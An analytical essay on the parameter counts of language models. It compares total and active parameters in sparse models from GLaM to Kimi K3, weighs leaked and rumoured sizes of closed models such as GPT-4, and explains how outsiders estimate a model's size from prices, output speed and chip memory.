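*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the most complete answers. Every other layer of the model has 64 experts, and two of them process each token. The model beat GPT-3 by 3 to 6 points on average, depending on how many worked examples the prompt contained. The 6ND formula gives 3.5e23 FLOP for its training, about 10% more than for GPT-3.

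GLaM's training used only about a third as much electricity as GPT-3's, even though it did slightly more arithmetic, so the saving came from newer chips and better software. Sparsity may, however, have reduced the compute GLaM needed to match GPT-3. After 280 billion tokens, with about half of GPT-3's compute, GLaM already matched or beat GPT-3's scores. Better training data may explain part of this, but Du and colleagues also trained dense models on the same data, and at larger sizes the sparse models did better for the same arithmetic per token.

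M6-10T did much less training than its total suggests. The dimensions that Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *M6-10T*, report do confirm the size:

48 layers × 10,240 experts × 2 matrices × 1,024 × 9,984 = 10.05 trillion

The paper gives no active parameter count. The experts form 80 groups, and if the router picks one expert from each group, as in the team's earlier M6-T model, about 79 billion parameters are active. Training took around 10 days on 512 NVIDIA V100 chips. Even at their peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s each, the chips could have done only 5.5e22 FLOP in that time, less than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute.

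For most of its training steps, M6-10T had about 209 billion distinct parameters, not 10 trillion. To save memory, Lin and colleagues first trained a single layer's parameters and used them in all 48 layers. They then copied these into every layer and let the copies diverge. A step took 14 seconds in the first stage and about 180 in the second. Training took 15,000 steps over ten days, so if those times held throughout, about 11,000 steps used shared parameters and about 4,000 used the full set.

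Lin and colleagues judged the full model by its error on their own text. By that measure, it learned faster per training example than a one-trillion-parameter predecessor. They left open whether it would do better on actual tasks. Their paper is mainly about training huge models on limited hardware, and it succeeded in demonstrating that.

Persia and BaGuaLu were also engineering demonstrations. Persia is software for training recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. Its developers note that over 99.99% of the parameters in such a system can be in lookup tables, with rows for individual users and items. Each recommendation reads only a few rows, so the 100 trillion parameters describe a very large table rather than aKind of language model. BaGuaLu's developers timed the training of a 14.5-trillion-parameter model on a Chinese supercomputer with 37 million cores.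 Their figure of 174 trillion is the largest size the system could train, and they compared it with the number of synapses in a human brain.

Wu Dao 2.0 is the hardest to judge. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed institute, presented it as a finished text-and-image model and announced leading scores on nine benchmarks. But BAAI published no technical report giving the full model's active parameter count, token count or training schedule, so readers cannot answer the first three questions.

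### Switch's largest model against a smaller one

Switch Transformer is the only one of these projects whose developers published a direct test of whether the largest total was best. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, trained two large sparse models:

| Model | Total parameters | Arithmetic per sequence | Error after 500,000 steps (lower is better) | Exact answers on SQuAD |
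|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 0.89 trillion FLOP | 1.043 | 87.7% |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion FLOP | 1.008 | 89.6% |

Switch-XXL has a quarter of Switch-C's parameters but does seven times as much arithmetic, which Fedus and colleagues round up to ten. The two models were about equally good at predicting text, but Switch-XXL scored nearly two points higher after fine-tuning on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Fedus and colleagues called this a striking anomaly and suggested that quality after fine-tuning depends on both arithmetic per token and total parameters, in a poorly understood way.

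This is only one test, and the smaller model also had slightly lower error before fine-tuning. But later experiments on reasoning support the same conclusion, and the smaller model achieved its result even though its training was too unstable for Fedus and colleagues to complete the planned million steps.

Switch-C's 1.6 trillion parameters helped it reach a given error four times faster than T5-XXL, a dense model with 11 billion parameters, on the same compute budget. About 1.5 billion of Switch-C's parameters were active, which gives a sparsity factor of about 1,000. No model in the 2023–2026 table above has a factor over 35.

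Switch-C's training compute is uncertain because two estimates are hard to reconcile. With 500 billion tokens, 6ND gives less than 5e21 FLOP, but a 2021 Google study of training energy by Patterson and colleagues puts a 1.5-trillion-parameter Switch model at 8.2e22 FLOP. Even the higher figure is only about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute.

### The dense models of the time

The dense models announced in the same years had far fewer parameters. The compute figures below are estimated with 6ND from the developers' published parameter and token counts.

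| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2e23 FLOP |
| Megatron-Turing (Microsoft and NVIDIA, 2021) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6e23 FLOP |
| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0e23 FLOP |
| GLaM, for comparison | 96.6 billion | 600 billion | 6.2 | 3.5e23 FLOP |
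| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9e23 FLOP |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5e24 FLOP |

PaLM has less than half of GLaM's total parameters but took seven times as much compute to train. Among the models of 2021 and 2022, BaGuaLu and Persia have the most total parameters, and PaLM has fewer than any of the six sparse systems, but PaLM used by far the most training compute.

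### How the totals became a Chinese lead

Much of the press ranked models by total parameters. In June 2021, *Engadget* described Wu Dao 2.0 as roughly ten times the size of GPT-3, and the *South China Morning Post* reported that Beijing-funded researchers had surpassed Google and OpenAI. The next month, *Forbes* covered the model under the headline "Bigger, Stronger, Faster AI From China".

Wu Dao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 (1.75 trillion against 175 billion), but it used only some of them on each token, while GPT-3 used all of its parameters. If Wu Dao 2.0 was as sparse as Switch-C, GPT-3 did about a hundred times as much arithmetic per token, but if it was as sparse as GLaM, the two models did similar amounts. BAAI's announcement didn't give enough information to tell which was the case, so it couldn't show who was ahead.

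The comparison also came up in policy debates about competition between the United States and China. In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding disputed the idea of a Chinese lead, writing that Chinese language models trailed American ones and relied heavily on American research.

### Why the race stopped

In its Chinchilla study of March 2022, DeepMind concluded from more than 400 training runs that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. To test this, it trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times as many tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing on most tests. A high parameter count could therefore just as well mean that a developer had divided its compute badly between model size and training text as that the model was more capable.

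The study covered dense models, so it isn't direct evidence against sparse ones, where adding experts barely reduces the amount of text a model can be trained on with a given amount of compute. But its result did undermine the habit of treating parameter count as a measure of progress.

Sparse models also had practical problems. Fedus and colleagues wrote that few developers used them because they were complex, required communication between chips and were unstable to train. Du and colleagues added that a sparse model needs more chips to hold it, which makes it expensive to serve when there are few users. In 2023 OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4, so its rivals no longer had an official parameter count to exceed.

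How much each of these mattered is a matter of judgement. Developers stopped competing publicly over total parameter counts but kept building large sparse models without announcing their size.

### Kimi K3 and the other large models of 2026

The contest resumed in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) led with the model's total of 2.8 trillion parameters, much as the press had with Wu Dao 2.0. This time, most of the five questions can be answered.

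The model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters. Multiplying the 2.8 trillion total by 16/896, from the phrase "16 out of 896 experts", gives only 50 billion. This estimate is too low because everything outside those 896 experts, including two shared experts per layer, runs for every token.

The card also has enough detail to check the total. K3's routed experts work on a compressed version of each token, 3,584 numbers long instead of 7,168, so each expert has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 = 33.0 million parameters. In each of 92 layers a token skips 880 experts:

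- Skipped experts: 92 × 880 × 33.0 million = 2.674 trillion
- Active parameters: 0.104 trillion
- Total: 2.778 trillion

This total matches the 2.78 trillion parameters in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技). Using the full width of 7,168 would double the size of the experts and give a total of more than 5 trillion.

Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many tokens it trained K3 on. According to 腾讯科技, it also hasn't disclosed the number or type of chips or the GPU-hours, so neither method of estimating compute works. Each trillion tokens would take 6.3e23 FLOP. Training would come to 9.7e24 FLOP with the 15.5 trillion tokens that *Kimi K2* (2025) reports for Moonshot's earlier model, or 2.1e25 FLOP with the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP lies between these two estimates.

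K3 is a finished model, and Moonshot tested it on dozens of benchmarks against the best American models. In its announcement, the Kimi team acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Some of the tests are Moonshot's own, but outside evaluators agree that K3 was close to the frontier at release. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 ranked second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis.

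Outside testing can also uncover weaknesses. By November, researchers were testing a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes an exercise in which a team had to choose a landing site for a jet, with the relevant facts split among its members. The model failed all six runs. In one, it agreed to land on a flooded runway without asking what a teammate knew about it.

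**Access.** Moonshot released K3's parameters on 27 July 2026, and others soon examined them. For example, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) used the released configuration to work out how K3's 93 layers divide between two kinds of attention. Running the model is harder because the routed experts alone take about 1.4 terabytes at 4.25 bits per parameter. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许, 2026) reports that the licence requires companies selling access to the model to have a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million in 12 months.

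The number of training tokens is also known for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion active). Its main training run took about 9.7e24 FLOP, as calculated earlier, about 30 times as much as GPT-3's.

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has about as many total parameters as V4-Pro, and they are also available for download. Its attention and dense blocks contain 31.4 billion parameters. If all of these are used for every token, as in an ordinary transformer, the model's active count must be higher than 31.4 billion.

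### Plans for up to 10 trillion

| Developer | Reported size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 2.7 trillion | *The Information*, July 2026, citing two people familiar with the project |
| ByteDance | Up to 10 trillion | *Financial Times*, August 2026, citing unnamed sources |
| Alibaba | 5 to 10 trillion | Public statement by its chief executive, September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | About 2 trillion in training, 8 trillion planned | *The Information*, and remarks at an investor meeting, September 2026 |

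Some of these plans are firmer than others. *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) reported that MiniMax's model could arrive as early as the third quarter and would be China's largest. Moonshot announced the slightly larger K3 eight days later. According to Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model*, ByteDance had already started training but hadn't fixed the final size, and the *Financial Times* couldn't verify the details. The Alibaba and DeepSeek figures come from *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅. Alibaba had already previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-Max, in July.

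The reported sizes are total parameter counts, which don't determine how much computation the models use. A 10-trillion-parameter model would use about 375 billion parameters per token at K3's sparsity and about 306 billion at V4-Pro's. But its developer could keep the active count at K3's 104 billion and only add experts. For the same number of training tokens, the model with 375 billion active parameters would take 3.6 times as much compute as the one with 104 billion.

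### What differs from 2021

The biggest change is that trillion-parameter models now use much more computation. K3 uses about 70 times as many parameters per token as Switch-C did, and V4-Pro trained on 55 times as many tokens as GLaM. Developers also now sell access to these models in competition with the best closed models. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for K3, a price that *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* describes as no discount.

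Developers may also have a better reason to want large totals. 虎嗅 argues that AI agents carry out long tasks with many kinds of steps and can fail because of a single weak skill, so room for more knowledge matters more in an agent than in a chatbot. This is plausible, and total parameters do help a model store facts. But it's an argument about motives that no experiment supports, and DeepSeek matched V4-Pro's base model a few months later with far fewer parameters.

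K3's scores don't show how much its size contributed either. Moonshot says changes to the architecture, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability. Without K3's token count or training compute, outsiders can't check that figure. Free Press Journal also reports that a senior US official alleged Moonshot trained K3 partly on the output of Claude Fable. If that is true, some of K3's ability came from another company's model. 许 notes that Moonshot hasn't released all of its training data, the reward models that scored K3's answers or the full training pipeline, which would help to settle the question.

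## Weighing leaked and rumoured sizes of closed models

Anyone can check Kimi K3's size against its published files. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their main closed models, so the available figures come from leaks, executives' remarks and guesses. The most detailed leak puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion total parameters and 280 billion active. OpenAI has never confirmed it, but the main figures are consistent with each other, and some have support from NVIDIA, which sells AI chips to OpenAI.

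### The GPT-4 reports of 2023

OpenAI's March 2023 paper on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Ten days later, the news site Semafor put the model at 1 trillion parameters, as quoted in *GPT-4*, a page by Thompson (2023) that collects reports about the model. Semafor had spoken to eight people for a story about OpenAI's history, so it isn't clear how many of them discussed the model's size.

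In June 2023, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, described GPT-4 as an eight-way mixture with "220 billion in each head" on the Latent Space podcast episode *Commoditizing the Petaflop*. He named no source, and the hosts called the discussion "mostly rumor". Reports such as The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) gave the total as 1.76 trillion parameters (8 × 220 billion). Soumith Chintala of Meta wrote that he "might have heard the same". According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed*, Mikhail Parakhin, who led AI work on Microsoft's Bing, had hinted at it the day before.

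Patel and Wong (2023) published the detailed figures in July in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis that cites "many sources". Its free opening puts GPT-4 above 1 trillion parameters and argues that a dense model of that size would run too slowly on the chips of the time. The rest was for subscribers, but a summary soon leaked on Twitter. According to the summary, GPT-4 has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, uses two of them per token, and has about 55 billion shared parameters for attention.

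### Checking the leak's arithmetic

| Quantity | Leaked figure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | About 1.8 trillion | 16 × 111 + 55 = 1,831 billion |
| Active parameters | About 280 billion | 2 × 111 + 55 = 277 billion |
| Training compute, from 13 trillion tokens | 2.15e25 FLOP | 6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion = 2.16e25 |
| Training compute, from the chips | 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilisation | 1.9e25 to 2.4e25 |
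| Tokens per expert in each batch | 7.5 million | 60 million × 2 / 16 = 7.5 million |
| Cost at $1 per chip-hour | $63 million | 54 to 60 million chip-hours, so $54–60 million |
| Arithmetic per token | 560 trillion FLOP | 2 × 280 billion = 560 billion |

The chip estimate uses the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. The two figures that don't fit are the cost, which is slightly high, and the number of operations per token, which is a thousand times too high. The second looks like a unit error, because the summary's figure for an equally large dense model is too high by the same factor.

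Using the total parameter count instead of the active count would give 6 × 1.8 trillion × 13 trillion = 1.4e26 FLOP, about 6.5 times too much. The chips couldn't have done that much, because even at peak speed for 100 days they would have reached only 6.7e25 FLOP.

A comment in the leaked thread seems to make a similar mistake when it suggests that OpenAI should have used twice as many tokens to follow DeepMind's Chinchilla study. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 280 billion active parameters needs 5.6 trillion tokens, less than half of the 13 trillion the leak reports. The reported 13 trillion would be too few only if the calculation used a parameter count much closer to the total.

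Figures can be consistent without being true. Anyone who knows the 6ND formula can calculate the compute from the parameters and tokens, then choose a utilisation that fits the chips. The leaked compute figure is so close to 6ND that Patel and Wong may have calculated it that way themselves. The check does show that the main figures are consistent with each other and that 280 billion is the right parameter count for estimating compute.

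Hotz's account may not be independent of the leak. Two experts of 111 billion parameters make 222 billion, and 16 experts make eight such pairs, so "8 × 220 billion" could be a garbled version of the same design. The difference hardly changes the total parameter count, but it affects the compute estimate. If each of Hotz's eight parts were an expert, training on 13 trillion tokens would take 1.7e25 FLOP with one expert used per token and 3.4e25 with two. Thompson's one-line summary of the leak gives 15 experts of 120 billion, which also makes 1.8 trillion, but the 15 seems to come from the number of groups of chips that held the model.

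### NVIDIA's 1.8-trillion-parameter model

In March 2024, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed results for a model labelled GPT-MoE-1.8T. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) treated this as a possible accidental confirmation. AIwire (2024) reported that Huang attributed about 1.8 trillion parameters and "several trillion tokens" to GPT-4 itself.

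Huang also gave a training figure of "30 billion quadrillion" operations, according to ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC*. That is 3e25 FLOP, about 40% above the leak. The figure could come from 277 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, or from wrongly using the total of 1.8 trillion parameters with 2.8 trillion tokens, so it doesn't help to confirm the active count.

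NVIDIA's *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* gives its 1.8-trillion-parameter example 16 experts, which matches SemiAnalysis's account of GPT-4 rather than Hotz's. It doesn't name OpenAI or state how many experts each token uses. NVIDIA's staff could have known GPT-4's design, or they could have built a realistic test case from the leak. GPT-4's total is probably close to 1.8 trillion. The evidence for the active count is much weaker because it comes only from SemiAnalysis.

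### Grading the evidence by who could know

| Source of the figure | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chief | Elon Musk on Grok | High, allowing for rounding and promotion |
| A supplier or partner with access | Huang on GPT-4 | Moderate; the speaker may be repeating a leak |
| Reporters citing people with knowledge | SemiAnalysis on GPT-4; the *Financial Times* on ByteDance | Moderate, and higher if the details can be checked |
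| People at other companies repeating what they heard | Hotz and Chintala on GPT-4 | Low |
| "Industry estimates" and tables of estimates | Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Low, unless the method is public |
| Community rumour | OpenAI's Astra | Very low |

Musk told investors in November 2025 that Grok 5, then in training at his company xAI, had 6 trillion parameters. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* notes that this was double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. Musk was in a position to know these figures, but he had a reason to impress investors, and the design of an unfinished model can change. His remarks about a rival's model would deserve far less weight because he would have less access to it.

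A single article can contain evidence of very different quality. According to 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026), the *Financial Times* based its figure for ByteDance's planned model on three people with knowledge of the project, but had only industry estimates for Anthropic's most advanced model, Mythos 5 (about 8 trillion parameters), and the more widely available Fable 5 (about 5 trillion). The headline of Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026) compares the two companies' models without noting this difference.

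By September, 虎嗅 was repeating the estimate for Mythos 5 alongside a community rumour that Astra was in the 10-trillion-parameter class. Neither figure came with a method that outsiders could test.

Thompson also maintains a widely used table of model sizes. Thompson (2026) explains that italics mark his own estimates and that an entry of 2 trillion means roughly 1 to 3 trillion. He draws on prices, test scores, chip supply and private contacts at AI companies. He had listed both Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion before Musk gave that figure. This is evidence in the table's favour, but the two models share a base, so it counts as only one correct estimate. Copying an estimate from the table without its italics makes it look like an established fact.

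### How a guess became a citation

The figure of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o shows how this happens.

1. On 13 December 2024, Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used price and speed to estimate that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters. He took GPT-4's leaked total as his starting point and warned that the result could easily be off by a factor of 2.
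2. On 30 December, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024), in *MEDEC*, a Microsoft and University of Washington study of errors in medical notes, listed GPT-4o at "~200B". They noted that most of their sizes were estimates. A revision in January added that the sizes came only from public articles, which the authors couldn't vouch for, and cited Thompson's website among others.
3. In April 2025, Kellogg (2025) posted that a Microsoft paper "lists the previously unknown model sizes" of popular closed models, leaving out the caveat.
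4. In September 2026, *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) cited the medical paper for GPT-4o's size. It kept the warning that this was a third-party estimate, but a reader who sees only the reference finds an academic paper by Microsoft researchers.

It isn't clear whether the medical paper's figure of 200 billion came from Erdil, Thompson or someone else. Thompson's *Models Table* page lists the paper among work from major institutions, apparently as an example of research that uses the table. Thompson also cites Erdil's 200 billion as independent support for his own estimate of the size of OpenAI's o1, although Erdil was writing about GPT-4o.

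There are good reasons to doubt that the list was inside information, although Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI made it look that way. The Microsoft authors worked on health AI, and their figure for GPT-4, 1.76 trillion parameters, equals Hotz's 8 × 220 billion. They also listed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 175 billion, less than half of Erdil's guess of 400 billion.

Checking a figure against its cited source can also reveal errors. Thompson's GPT-4 page gives 1.76 trillion parameters but cites Semafor, which reported 1 trillion. The page also lists GPT-4 as 5.7 times the size of GPT-3, which is the ratio for 1 trillion parameters. The ratio for 1.76 trillion would be about 10.

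Researchers can describe closed models without giving their sizes. *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers, reports the exact model names and settings for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of estimating their sizes. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (2026) lists GPT-4o's size as unknown in its table, but uses estimates from Wikipedia, The Decoder, TechCrunch and Reddit in one of its charts.

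### Total or active

The Reddit thread behind that chart argues that GPT-4o mini has about 8 billion *active* parameters. Ben Abacha and colleagues also list the model at about 8 billion, without saying whether this is the total or active count, and group it with a 7-billion-parameter model. If GPT-4o mini has 8 billion active parameters and its sparsity is in the range of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, its total would be between 46 and about 180 billion.

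Even official announcements can lead readers to confuse active and total parameter counts. Willison (2026) corrected a post that had mistaken the active counts of two Microsoft models for their totals. One has 137 billion total parameters and 5 billion active, and the other has 1 trillion total and 35 billion active.

A figure in the trillions is almost certainly a total, since the largest active count in the tables above is 540 billion, for the dense model PaLM. Smaller figures are harder to classify, especially when someone has inferred them from prices, which depend partly on active parameters. Erdil's estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o is explicitly a total, and would mean about 30 billion active parameters if GPT-4o had the sparsity factor from the GPT-4 leak.

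The reports on Mythos 5 don't specify whether the 8 trillion parameters are total or active. If they are total, the model would have about 245 billion active parameters at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's sparsity, 300 billion at Kimi K3's, or 1.2 trillion at GPT-4's. Even if the total is correct, estimates of training compute for the same number of tokens would therefore span a fivefold range.

### What developers have confirmed

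As of late 2026, Musk's statements are the only developer confirmation of any figure below. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly rejected an earlier rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters. But OpenAI's later silence about the 1.8 trillion figure isn't evidence for it, since the company's stated policy was to withhold the size whether or not outsiders guessed correctly. Free Press Journal notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose parameter counts for any of its models, so its silence about Mythos 5 is equally uninformative.

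| Model | Figure in circulation | Total or active | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion and 280 billion | Total and active | Not confirmed |
| GPT-4o | 200 billion | Total | Not confirmed |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 billion | Sources differ or don't specify | Not confirmed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 175 or 400 billion | Not stated | Not confirmed |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 trillion | Not stated, almost certainly total | Confirmed by Musk |
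| Grok 5 | 6 trillion | Not stated, almost certainly total | Stated by Musk during training |
| Mythos 5 | 8 trillion | Not stated, probably total | Not confirmed |
| Fable 5 | 5 trillion | Not stated, probably total | Not confirmed |
| Astra | 10 trillion | Not stated, probably total | Not confirmed |

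## Estimating a closed model's size from price, speed and API outputs

Outsiders estimate a closed model's size from its published price and its output speed, which anyone can measure, along with guesses about profit margins and chips. Reasonable changes to the guesses can move an estimate by a factor of ten. In December 2026, one estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models fell from 650 billion to 450 billion active parameters the day after Anthropic released one fact about its training compute.

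| Signal | What it mainly reflects | Largest unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Price of input tokens | Active parameters | Profit margin, utilisation |
| Output speed with one user | Active parameters | Delays between chips |
| Output speed in a busy service | Total parameters and the KV cache | Number of chips, bits per parameter |
| Price of output tokens | Total parameters and the KV cache | Length of conversations, profit margin |
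| Memory of the chips that run the model | Upper limit on total parameters | Which chips, bits per parameter |
| Output probabilities | Width | Number of layers and experts |

### From an input price to active parameters

Most of the cost of processing a prompt comes from arithmetic, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. If we know what a developer spends to process a million prompt tokens, we can estimate the model's active parameter count.

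Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose its margin is 70% and the chips cost $2 an hour, have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s (about 1e15) and run at 40% utilisation.

1. The developer spends 30% of $5, or $1.50, on each million tokens.
2. That pays for 0.75 chip-hours, or 2,700 seconds.
3. In that time the chip does 2,700 × 989 trillion × 0.4 = 1.07e18 FLOP.
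4. Dividing by a million tokens and by 2 gives 534 billion active parameters.

Each assumption has a large effect on the answer:

| Change to one assumption | Active parameters |
|---|---|
| None | 534 billion |
| Utilisation of 20% | 267 billion |
| Margin of 85% | 267 billion |
| Margin of 50% | 890 billion |
| Chips at $3 an hour | 356 billion |
| 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the peak speed | 1,068 billion |

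Several of these assumptions can be wrong at once. An 85% margin, 30% utilisation and chips at $3 an hour would give an estimate of about 130 billion parameters. A 50% margin, 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic at the original chip price would give 2.2 trillion.

We can test the price-based estimate on Kimi K3 because its active parameter count is public. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens at launch, which gives 320 billion active parameters under the original assumptions, but the model has 104 billion. To get the true figure, we would have to assume a margin of about 90% or a utilisation of about 13%.

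The margin used must also be the one for input tokens, which can differ from a company's overall margin. Output tokens have their own price and cost, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for input it has recently processed and cached, which is most input. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimated Anthropic's margin on Opus 4.8 at 89% for uncached input, 64% for output and 83–84% overall. On these estimates, using the overall margin in the calculation above would overstate the active parameter count by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5.

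### What output speed reflects

When a model generates text for a single user, the chips read only the active parameters at each step. For a large batch, they read most of the total parameters, plus every user's KV cache.

Suppose a provider runs Kimi K2 at 4 bits per parameter on a server with eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips, which together can read 38.4 terabytes a second from memory. The active parameters take up 16 gigabytes, and all the parameters together take up 520 gigabytes.

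- One user: 16 GB / 38.4 TB/s = 0.4 milliseconds per token, or up to 2,400 tokens a second
- Large batch: 520 GB / 38.4 TB/s = 13.5 milliseconds, or up to 74 tokens a second for each user

Real speeds are lower, especially for one user, because the chips also have to exchange results at every layer. Since a commercial service normally runs large batches, its speed is better evidence of total parameters than of active parameters.

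Output prices are harder to interpret because, in long conversations, reading the KV cache can cost a provider at least as much as reading the parameters. Nesov estimated that output tokens cost Anthropic about 16 times as much as input tokens when conversations average 500,000 tokens, but Anthropic charges only five times as much. Estimating size from the output price therefore requires assuming a typical conversation length, which developers rarely publish.

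### Erdil's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In December 2024 Erdil used output prices and speeds to estimate the total sizes of two closed models, while arguing that leading models had shrunk since GPT-4. The figures are for short conversations, where the KV cache matters less.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for each user | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
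| GPT-4 | $60 | Not given | 1.8 trillion, from the leak |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | At most about 55 | No estimate |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | $10 | 100–150 | About 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | About 60 | About 400 billion |

Erdil started from an internal Epoch AI model that calculated the cost per token of serving GPT-4 and several scaled-down versions of it at each output speed. The model assumed that H200 chips cost $3 an hour. Erdil then looked for a version that OpenAI could comfortably run at over 100 tokens a second and sell at a profit for $10. Its size depended on the assumed profit, but was about an eighth of GPT-4's. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, which Erdil rounded to 200 billion.

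The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is looser. It cost $15 per million output tokens and ran at about 60 tokens a second. Erdil calculated that a very well optimised system might just be able to serve the original GPT-4 at that price and speed without a loss. Anthropic probably charged well above cost, so its model had to be considerably smaller. Its speed also barely fell with 100,000 tokens of context. Erdil called 400 billion parameters a reasonable guess.

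Prices alone give a rough check on Erdil's estimate that GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters. GPT-4o cost a sixth as much as GPT-4, and a sixth of GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters is 300 billion, within the factor of 2 that Erdil allowed for error. But if GPT-4 Turbo was as large as GPT-4 and OpenAI had learned to run it more cheaply, GPT-4o's price should be compared with Turbo's $30. GPT-4o cost a third of that, so it would have 600 billion parameters, three times Erdil's estimate.

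Speed leaves even more room. At 150 tokens a second, a server with eight H200s can read at most 256 gigabytes per token. That allows:

- 128 billion parameters at 8 bits, if half the reading is KV cache
- 256 billion at 8 bits, if the KV cache is negligible
- 512 billion at 4 bits
- 1.5 trillion at 4 bits, if each pass through the model produces three tokens

The last case relies on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Erdil's estimate of 200 billion is plausible within this range, but it depends on how OpenAI ran the model and on GPT-4o having roughly the same shape as GPT-4. A sparser model could have more total parameters for the same amount of arithmetic.

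### Nesov's limit from the memory of linked chips

In 2026 Nesov took a different approach, starting from the hardware a developer could have used. The fastest links connect only a limited group of chips, such as the 8 in an older NVIDIA server or the 72 in a newer rack. A sparse model sends tokens between chips at every layer, so it runs much more efficiently if each layer's experts fit within one such group. The method has four steps:

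1. Add up the memory of one linked group.
2. Set aside half for the KV cache.
3. Divide the other half by the bytes per parameter.
4. Multiply by the number of groups that can work in a chain without making output too slow.

The half in step 2 is a rule of thumb. All the users in a batch share the time spent reading the parameters, and more conversations fit in memory when the parameters take up less of it. If the parameters take up more than half the memory, each user's share of that time is longer than the time spent reading the user's own KV cache.

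Step 4 depends on how long a group takes to read its whole memory. Epoch AI's *is a compute crunch coming* gives 13.4 terabytes of memory for NVIDIA's GB200 rack and 20.7 for the GB300, both with a reading speed of 576 terabytes a second. A full read therefore takes 23 milliseconds on the GB200 and 36 on the GB300. If that time is T and the chain has N groups, each user waits N × T/2 while every group reads its parameters and another T/2 while the groups read the caches in use, so a pass takes about (N + 1) × T/2.

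Nesov allowed 37.5 milliseconds per pass, enough for 80 tokens a second if speculative decoding yields three tokens at a time. Two GB200 racks meet this limit at about 35 milliseconds, but two GB300 racks take 54.

| Linked group | Memory | Longest chain | Limit at 8 bits | Limit at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100 chips | 0.64 TB | 2 | 0.64 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 8 H200 chips | 1.1 TB | 1 | 0.55 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
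| 64 Trainium 2 chips (Amazon) | 6 TB | 1 | 3 trillion | 6 trillion |
| 72-chip GB200 rack | 13.4 TB | 2 | 13 trillion | 27 trillion |
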